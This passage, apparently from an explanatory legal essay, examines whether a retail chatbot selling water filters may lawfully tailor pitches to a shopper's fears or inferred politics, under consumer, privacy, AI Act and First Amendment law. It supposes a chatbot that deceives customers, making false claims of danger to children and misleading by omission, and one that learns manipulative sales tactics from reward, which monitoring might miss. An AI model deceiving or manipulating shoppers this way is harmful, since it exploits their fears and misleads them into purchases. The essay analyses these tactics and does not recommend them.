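| "Your water will probably make your children ill" | Probably ordinary data | Unlawful, since tests show the water is safe | Deceptive |
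| "Independent families don't rely on the government for water" | Probably sensitive, so it needs explicit consent | Usually lawful | Lawful |

A customer who is truthfully told that a filter removes lead may reasonably assume that her water contains lead. If the chatbot has town test results showing no lead and doesn't mention them, the store may have misled her by omission. The store could avoid this by having the chatbot add, "Your town's latest report found no lead, but old pipes in your house could still add some."

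The exaggeration is unlawful almost everywhere, even if the chatbot says it to everyone. Knowing the shopper's fear makes the false claim more effective, and may help prove that the store was exploiting her. The AI Act would add much larger fines only if significant harm was likely.

The political appeal makes almost no claims that could be proven false, so deception law mostly doesn't cover it. In Europe, the store's legal problem is that it inferred the customer's politics to choose the appeal. It wouldn't need to do this if the chatbot made the same appeal to every customer. In most of the United States, the store can legally infer a customer's politics and use that inference to sell.

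### Free speech

American legislatures couldn't easily ban the lawful pitches. The First Amendment doesn't protect false or misleading advertising, but the government needs a substantial reason to restrict truthful advertising, and the restriction must fit that reason fairly well.

The most relevant precedent is *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the US Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that barred the use of pharmacy records for marketing without the prescribing doctor's consent but allowed it for other purposes, such as research. Drug companies used these records to learn what each doctor prescribed and to tailor their sales visits. The court objected that the law singled out certain speakers and messages, and said Vermont couldn't justify it on the grounds that tailored pitches were persuasive.

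A law that banned only sellers from using inferred political beliefs would be open to the same challenge. A general privacy law limiting what anyone could do with such data would be more likely to survive one, as would a rule requiring customers' consent before a business records their beliefs. Rules against refusing service are easier to defend. Volokh thinks bans on political discrimination by businesses are generally constitutional in many situations, partly because courts accept similar bans on religious discrimination.

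### Proving what the chatbot did

A customer sees only her own conversation, so she can't tell whether the chatbot chose an argument for her or gives it to everyone. She can ask for her data under the GDPR or California's law, but the store may have no inference on file. A language model can adapt its answer to her distrust of government without the store recording a label such as "distrusts government." European regulators could still treat the chat as sensitive data, since it reveals the same opinion, but they would first have to learn what it contained.

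Discrimination claims face similar difficulties even in places that protect political beliefs. Volokh describes a woman in Madison who accused a tavern of treating her badly because she had been putting up signs in support of the police. The city's equal opportunities commission rejected her claim because it didn't have enough evidence that the signs were the reason for the treatment. A customer making such a claim about a chatbot would have no witness who could explain the decision.

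The chatbot's instructions would often be the best evidence. A regulator that obtained a prompt telling the chatbot to stress danger to children, whatever the local water tests showed, would have a strong case. If the chatbot had learned the tactic by being rewarded for sales, the prompt might look harmless, and the regulator would need a large sample of conversations. The results of Shen and colleagues suggest that automated searches for manipulative language could miss the most effective conversations.

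Consumer law is easier to enforce than the AI Act in this respect. A regulator can compare a chatbot's warning about tap water with the water report and show that the warning was false and likely to affect purchases. Under the AI Act, it would also have to link the chatbot's technique to a decision that the customer wouldn't otherwise have made, and link that decision to significant harm. The first link would be hard to prove if the shopper was already frightened when she arrived, because she might well have bought a water filter anyway.
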